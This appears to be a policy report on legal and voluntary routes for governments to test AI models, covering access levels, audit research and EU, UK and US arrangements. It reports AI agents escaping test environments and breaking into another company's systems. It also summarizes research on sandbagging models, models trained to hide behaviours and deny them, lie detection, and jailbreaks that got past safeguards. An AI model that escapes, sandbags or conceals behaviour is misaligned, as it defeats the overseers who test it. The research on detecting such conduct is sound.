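# Legal powers to make AI developers give governments access to their models

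## Levels of access to a model and the routes by which governments get it

An advanced AI model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which run on computers that the developer owns or rents. People outside the company normally use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send an input over the internet and read the output. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone, including a government, can download and test those models. When the weights are not published, officials depend on the developer to learn whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

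Governments can get access to a model by asking the developer or by using a law that obliges it to cooperate. Requests usually come through a specialized body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the developer decides what access to give and for how long. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a power to compel cooperation for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The United States has used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information for national defense.

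*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, treats an external regulator as the typical "black-box" investigator, who can see a model's inputs, outputs and visible behavior but needs the cooperation of the model's holder to see more. Even investigators invited by a developer may get only limited access. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the only external investigation was by three researchers working for the evaluation nonprofit METR, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their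 report.

### From documents to data centers

Much of the vocabulary for degrees of access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI. Black-box access means inputs and outputs only, white-box access means everything inside the model, and grey-box access covers anything in between. The paper also added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code and data about how the developer built the system. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while later writers class most of it as grey-box. Because the labels are loose, it is safer for legal purposes to name the specific kind of access, such as fine-tuning.

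Documents are usually the least burdensome form of access for a developer to provide. They include descriptions of the training data and methods, the results of the company's own tests, and lists of its safeguards. An examiner can use them to see which tests the developer skipped, trace a fault back to a dataset, and compare the company's conduct with its written policy, but cannot use them to check what the model does. A document may also contain only an assurance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

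A public API lets the examiner test the product that customers use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because queries produce concrete evidence about the actual system, work regardless of its internal design, and reflect how it would behave in practice. But the developer's filters and usage limits stay in place. If the model does not explain how to culture a pathogen, the examiner cannot tell whether it lacks the capability or a safeguard blocked the answer, and a cap on queries can leave too few samples for a statistically sound result. The model is also already on the market, so the findings come too late to inform the decision to release it.

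The next step up is an API without those filters and limits, ideally before release. The developer can switch off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and can offer a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. It can also show the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. The examiner can then estimate the most the model can do, and can measure how much protection the filters add by running the same prompts with and without them. A developer may go further and reveal the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. This makes estimates more precise, though Charnock and colleagues warn that it can let an outsider work out details of the model's architecture.

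Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the examiner chooses. It brings out knowledge that earlier training suppressed but did not erase, and it shows what a customer with fine-tuning rights, or someone who stole the model, could turn it into. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, since the examiner can upload the examples and query the result.

Source code is the human-written software that trains or runs the model. Examiners can read it to see how the filters work and how training data was fed to the model, and having it saves them weeks of rebuilding test tools the developer already has. Code alone does not give them a working model, because they would also need the weights, which come from a training run few examiners could afford to repeat.

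An examiner who has the weights can read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Gradients let the examiner search for harmful prompts systematically instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of activations with a model that may flatter its users' politics. Queries can only turn up instances of flattery or fail to find any. But if a classifier cannot tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the examiner has better grounds to think that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

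A government can get this access without holding a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an examiner can run any analysis on the weights through a controlled interface but cannot copy them. In their comparison, this allows every test of the model itself that full possession would. Designing an interface that was both flexible and secure enough was still an open research problem when they wrote. Alternatively, they suggest sending examiners to the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

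An examiner can also be given access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, including its logs, deployment settings and records of computing use. With these, the examiner can check that the model under test is the one customers get, and whether the company has others it has not mentioned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits into four levels by how much deception they can rule out. An audit at the first level, done in a few weeks through an API, will miss undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment. The second level takes several months and wider access to company records, and can confirm which model is in use but will still miss secret training runs. The third can find most of those runs, using detailed logs and a full account of the company's computing power. The fourth is meant to catch even a company determined to cheat, and requires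 tamper-evident records and checks on the chips themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They roughly estimate that audits would cost from $300,000 at the first level to several million dollars a year at the fourth. They were writing about private auditors, but a regulator with the same access would miss the same things.

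At every level of access, what examiners can test depends partly on how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, examiners mostly run existing tests, because designing a new test or repeating one that failed takes longer.

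### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues made the first full case that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. A language model has too many possible inputs to search, so queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. They relied on earlier results and ran no experiments. One such result was that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from optimizing a prompt against a model with public weights and then trying it on the closed one. An examiner with only API access can use the same method, so this example also counts against their position.

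Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, put the argument into mathematics. Suppose a model misbehaves only on a trigger that appears in a fraction ε of test inputs but in a larger fraction δ of real use. An examiner who draws m test inputs at random misses the trigger every time with probability (1 − ε)^m. To catch it at least once with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε queries. For a trigger that appears once in a million inputs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about three million queries. Srivastava also proves a floor under the examiner's average error in estimating the risk in real use, for the worst such model:

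error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

L is the difference in expected harm between triggered and ordinary inputs. As long as the examiner has little chance of encountering the trigger, the floor stays at roughly a fifth of δL or more, whatever statistical method the examiner uses. The result is much weaker against an examiner who chooses each query based on previous answers, because the floor is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is tiny when ε is tiny. To get a large gap again, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that nobody can find without a secret key. Someone could build such a model on purpose, but the theorems do not establish whether ordinary training produces anything like it.

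The strongest experimental evidence for deeper access concerns fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight published methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompting attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or activations. The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test correctly. The most successful removal method reduced the score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, but the best prompting attack raised it only to 28%, so an examiner who could only prompt the model through an API would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

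The fine-tuning in these tests used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. It recovered at least as much as the best prompting attack in 64 of the 65 altered versions of the model. It also recovered at least as much as a private attack, which AISI supplied and most of the team could not see, in 60 of the 65. All the versions were derived from one small model, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

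A model might also hide an ability by itself, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether people could detect models that underperform deliberately. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompting and probes (small classifiers that read activations), it spent up to 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. When the rules also allowed fine-tuning, it classified two of the five correctly.

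Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbagging models up to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which is why it scored low as a test for sandbagging. That matters less if an examiner wants to know what a model can do, rather than whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-trained models may be easier to train out of sandbagging than a model that learned to sandbag for its own reasons.

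Hidden habits, unlike hidden abilities, seem easier to find by prompting a model than by reading or altering its activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 concealed behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some of the easier targets but did little on the harder ones, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%.

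So deeper access does not help an examiner who cannot use it well. Part of the shortfall here came from the agent, which often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The result also does not show that public API access is enough. The three best tools fed the model raw text without the chat format, had it write the user's side of a conversation, or fixed the first words of its answer, and commercial APIs often allow none of these.

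Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the program that analyzes the results. To test lie detection on four open language models, they scored each detector by how often it would rank a lie above an honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to further layers added almost nothing. Even with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the detectors' training data.

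In another test, closer to a regulator's position, they checked whether an examiner could notice a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. With only the model's final answers, the examiner did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Detection improved once the examiner could see inside the model. The models were tiny classifiers, so the figures are a poor guide to commercial systems, but any remote examiner has to trust that the answers come from the right model. More queries helped far more than more access when the task was to estimate whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. On the present evidence, the most valuable addition to an unfiltered API is the right to fine-tune, which a developer can grant without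 giving up its weights.

### Four duties

Laws that reach into AI companies impose different obligations, and public debate often runs them together.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What officials still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| To report | Send specified information when a legal condition arises | Choose the questions |
| To answer questions | Respond to a request for documents or information | Check the answers against the model |
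| To admit testing | Let officials or their experts test the model | Put the model to work for themselves |
| To supply the model | Provide the model for the government's own use | Inspect its internals, unless the order adds that right |

According to Casper and colleagues, the US executive order of 2023 required developers of certain models to share with the federal government the results of tests they ran themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger it.

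The EU AI Act contains the next two duties. *Article 91* requires a provider, the Act's word for the developer, to give the European Commission documents and information on request, and *Article 92* requires it to open the model itself to the Commission for evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* presents these as steps in a sequence meant to escalate, with the document request as the foundation.

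Powers like those in Article 92 are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose models in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few were binding, and the most common form was self-assessment. A rule that a developer must test its own model gives officials something to read but no access to the model. Only two of the binding evaluation requirements applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

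An order to supply a model serves a different purpose from an order to submit it for testing. A defense ministry that wants a model for its own operations may have no interest in examining it. If the developer objects, it will probably be to how the ministry plans to use the model, whereas an objection to testing would concern trade secrets and security. Some laws can support more than one kind of demand. The Defense Production Act, for example, covers both gathering information and directing industry, so the name of the statute is not enough to identify which duty a government is invoking.

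### The parts of a compulsory power

Any power to compel access needs six parts, and a gap in one can make the others useless. The trigger is the condition that allows the power to be used, such as the size of a model, an incident, or a suspicion that the developer has broken a rule. Under Article 92, for example, the Commission may evaluate a model to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The addressee is whoever must comply. They are easy to identify when one company trains, hosts and sells a model, but harder when the weights are stored on another firm's servers or the developer has no office in the country.

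Given the research above, a power's value depends mostly on its scope, meaning what the developer must open. A right to "access" that covers only the public API adds little to what any customer has. The EU text mentions APIs and further technical means, including source code, and the European Commission's implementing rules require the Commission to specify the means, components and conditions of access.

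A deadline stops the developer from agreeing to give access but providing it only after the model's release. A request under Article 92 must set a deadline and state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusal. The penalty has to outweigh what the developer would gain by refusing. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Court review protects the developer against a demand that goes too far, but it can also delay access until the findings no longer matter. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase such a fine.

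### Compute thresholds

Many laws on advanced AI use training compute as a trigger, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

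Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations (six times the product of the two numbers). That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its provider, but well below the 10^26 in the US order of 2023. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach the US figure.

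The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many current models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula should use the number of active parameters. If the model in the example activated a tenth of its parameters, its training would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds, although its weights file would be just as large. Each law's definition of the total determines whether it includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data or for later rounds of training. The developer has these figures, but a regulator has to estimate them from outside unless the law requires the developer to report them.

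## Access by agreement in the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU

When a government institute tests a model before release, it normally does so by agreement with the developer. The two first sign a general agreement, then settle the details for each model, such as which version the institute gets, for how long, and what it may publish. The institute usually tests the model through an API in the last days or weeks before launch. It sends its findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything or delay the release. If the developer declines to give access to a model, the institute has no legal remedy.

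### From the pledges of 2023 to the first joint tests

These arrangements grew out of promises that politicians obtained in 2023. In June, Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for research and safety. In July, the White House got a looser promise from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They committed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts." A company could have met this commitment by hiring a consultant, without any official seeing the model. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges didn't settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Fifteen companies had made the US commitments by the end of the year, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according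 to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

AISI opened in November 2023 and at first got little of the access that Sunak had announced. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Nick Clegg of Meta complained that companies could not go through separate tests in every country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but hard to put into practice. Sunak had not specified when a developer had to hand over a model or in what form, so it was hard to show that anyone had broken a promise.

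Access improved over the following months without any new law. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. NIST said the planned evaluations would facilitate "deep collaboration and exploratory research," which is closer to joint research than to inspection.

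The two institutes then tested two models together before release and published their findings. In November 2024 the US institute reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. In most cases the testers also got past the model's safeguards using public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a refusal). In December, OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the challenges, including three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited.

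Later tests gave the institutes deeper access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models without refusal training, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the chain of thought of the program that monitors for biological misuse. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI, as the US institute was by then called, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The access in these tests was roughly the unfiltered API access described in the previous section, with help from the developer's engineers. But testers could have very little time, as when AISI had only a few days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

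Developers also controlled much of what the public learned. After the two joint reports, the institutes' findings on commercial models often appeared only as short passages in the developers' own system cards, the documents that accompany a release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models but did not name most of them. In September 2025, CAISI published a long and unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed nobody's consent because anyone can download the models' weights.

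### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. Officials told reporters that the new agreements built on Biden-era ones, which the Trump administration had renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from the defense, energy and homeland security departments take part in the testing, according to the trade site Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

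With five leading US developers signed up, the system had fairly wide coverage, but its independence is more doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that it concentrates on national security and leaves out matters such as privacy. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, since they can refuse to let it test their next model. No published case shows that this changed a finding, but there are so few full reports that it would be difficult to tell.

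Access by agreement also depends on the government's goodwill. At the time of the May announcement, the Defense Department was in court with Anthropic over whether the department could declare the company a supply-chain risk. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) noted that this might complicate any evaluation agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, which was not involved in the dispute.

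### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding computer security flaws, and the White House began working on its own procedure. One draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while some in the industry wanted about 14, according to CNN reporting relayed by New Kerala (2026). President Trump called off the first signing at the last minute. The order he signed on June 2 set the period at up to 30 days.

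Two groups of lawyers have described how the US executive order works (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*; Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model." A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting several other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners," whom it selects together with the government, and only later to everyone else.

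Unlike with a compute threshold, a developer cannot check whether its own model meets this classified threshold without the government's help. But a capability test can catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. The tests, as the order describes them, measure hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone culturing a pathogen could fall outside the definition.

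The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers the government three days, or none, is still within the order's terms. The maximum roughly matches the EU code's benchmark for most evaluations. Levi and colleagues found no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that does so may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner for other companies' models. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer that skips the tests could face criticism if its model later harms national security.

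The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* quotes the same clause from the leaked draft, so it was not a late concession to the industry. The clause prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for a licensing system, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

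### A framework that few people have seen

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which officials finished by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the document is supposed to set out the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and how the government may use a model. These terms would show what access the government actually gets.

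The White House did not publish the terms of its AI testing framework. Companies agreed to the framework at a meeting on August 4, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even the companies at the meeting were not allowed to scan or photograph the final version and have had to rely largely on memory. The administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two had reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

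Some of the framework's contents leaked. It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art," according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Leaving out open models makes some sense after release, when the government can download them, but less sense before. A developer cannot take back published weights, so testers would have to find a serious danger before release for the finding to be of much use.

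A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The pressure this puts on companies was visible even before officials had finished the framework. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

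The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this episode and the export controls on Anthropic to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a longstanding critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own statement supports the central fact that the government asked for a delay and OpenAI agreed, though it did not want one. OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are harder to establish. The article treats the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier as an implicit threat, which is plausible, but OpenAI also had government contracts and a reputation to protect. Officials gained a say over the launch date and the first customers, which goes beyond access for testing. Under the June order, developers may choose to give officials that say but do not have to.

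### The interruption of British access

The secrecy also affected the UK. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, and the British government did not answer Axios' questions about it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, the second refusal within a month for Anthropic.

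In October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked US developers not to share new models with AISI before release and had now reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The timing suggests that the request caused the refusals, although neither report establishes this for each model. If it did, AISI lost access to two of the world's leading developers for several weeks because of a US government decision, and regained it when the US reversed that decision. The reversal allows the companies to share their models with AISI but does not require them to.

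### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (called SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments or broken into other organizations' systems.

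*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. This oversight is voluntary, and no layer gives officials access to a model or a copy of the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it to reporters as only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

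The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for its board committee to meet and review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and even the simplest kind of audit takes a few weeks, so a board committee that meets in January may have no external findings to review.

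The published deadlines also do not specify how much access an auditor gets. A company that hires an auditor by December 31 would meet the deadline whether it provided only documents and a public API or let the auditor fine-tune the model and read internal logs. The 2023 pledges had the same gap, but the new ones require each company to hire an auditor by a set date, so outsiders will be able to see whether it has.

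### What the EU gets from its code of practice

The European Union combines agreement with law. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Providers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

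Signatories with models that pose systemic risk mainly give the AI Office documents. They send it an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit risks, within five business days of confirming the framework. They must normally submit a model report by the time they put a model on the market, including evaluation results and samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They also report serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

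The code provides for independent evaluators, not officials, to examine the model itself. After release, signatories are to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. As written, this is deeper access than the US accord requires for its auditors. Signatories are exempt if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through this process. The AI Office can read what the provider reports about these tests, but if it wants to run its own and the provider does not offer access, it has to use its powers under the Act.

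There is one report of an EU body testing leading models directly, a one-line timeline entry for September 10, 2026 in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German website KIberblick. According to the entry, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both. The testing can't be treated as established, because the entry cites no statement by ENISA or either company and gives no details of the kind of access, its length or any results.

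If the entry is correct, ENISA probably got the models by agreement, since the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access. It would also have got at least one of them, Mythos 5, late. The US government restricted that model in June, so a test in September would have started about three months after Anthropic finished it. Testing at that stage can still help defenders find weaknesses in European networks before attackers do, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model.

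### Whether compulsion would sour cooperation

One argument for relying on agreements is that developers who cooperate give more than a law could easily compel. AISI could test unreleased safeguards because OpenAI's staff offered them and helped to make the tests work. A law that obliges a company to open an API can hardly make its engineers mention a weakness that the testers did not know to ask about. Once access is a legal duty, the company's lawyers have reason to supply only what the law demands and to treat every finding as possible evidence against their client. A developer might even run fewer tests of its own if officials could demand the results. Cooper and colleagues attribute the cut from 90 days to 30 in US policy partly to concern in the White House and the industry about making regulation more likely.

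Supporters of a statute reply that voluntary access fails when governments need it most, because a developer has the strongest reason to decline when its model is alarming or a rival is about to launch. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a version of this argument in a May 2026 letter to Trump, which welcomed the reported plans to screen models but held that Mythos had made "voluntary, developer-led oversight" inadequate (ARI 2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's case for mandatory vetting, adds that agencies have classified information that may bear on whether a model is safe to release. If so, a company's own tests cannot replace the government's, even if the company tests honestly.

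The British record gives some support to the first view. AISI went from almost no access in early 2024 to testing unreleased safeguards in 2025, without Parliament passing a law to bring this about. Useful findings probably helped, since a developer gains from learning about a flaw before its customers do. The interruption of September 2026 counts against that view, but it seems to have been caused by a request from Washington. It may have had little to do with reluctance by the companies, which is the problem supporters of a statute usually have in mind. A British law would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse the request, but it would also have exposed them to conflicting demands from two governments. If the US had replaced its request with a binding order, they would probably have obeyed the US, where they have their headquarters.

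The launch of GPT-5.6 tests the claim that coercion drives developers away. Two weeks after the government had acted against another company, OpenAI shared its plans with officials and accepted a limited launch that it did not want. Cooperation survived, at least on the surface, but a frightened company may hand over its model on time and still volunteer less about it, and nobody outside could see the difference. The case also shows a drawback of having no statute. OpenAI had to wait for an approval that had no published criteria, whereas a law that compelled access could set a time limit, define what officials may ask for and let a court review their requests.

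Experience in the EU suggests that legal powers and informal cooperation can coexist. The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2026. In September its spokesman said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Cornelißen, the first formal requests for information went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Companies seem to talk to officials partly because they could otherwise face a formal demand. But the powers have applied for only a short time, and talking to officials is a much smaller concession for a company than giving them access to a model.

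No government in these cases used the law to force a developer to submit a model for testing, so the cases don't show how developers would behave if one did. They are some evidence that developers do not necessarily stop cooperating when a government has compulsory powers, or even when it uses them harshly against a competitor.

A statute would also not solve the problem of capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that, under a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, the agency could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would then bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. CAISI would still depend on developers' help to finish in time, and would have to stay on good terms with the companies it was compelling.

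## When the EU may demand access to a model

Unlike AISI or CAISI, the European Commission can legally require a provider of a general-purpose model to give it access, but it needs grounds and often has to ask for documents first. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on these models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. A national regulator can ask the Commission to use these powers but cannot use them itself.

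### Monitoring, alerts and requests for information

The AI Office begins with monitoring, which includes reading the safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports that providers send it. A scientific panel helps it monitor. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

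The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert," a formal warning about a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's copy of the panel's rules, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.

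After an alert, the Commission may use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Recital 163, one of the Act's introductory notes, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 lets the Commission decide whether to follow up. The Commission can also act without an alert.

The European Commission can next request information from the provider. Article 91, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets it request the documentation that the Act already requires the provider to draw up, plus any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, which cannot question companies directly. Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for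 incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 does not limit how long this dialogue can last. In it, the provider can explain which documents exist, which helps officials ask for the right ones.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

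Documents may not settle the matter, and Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's text gives two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with its obligations, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient"; or
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel about a concrete risk.

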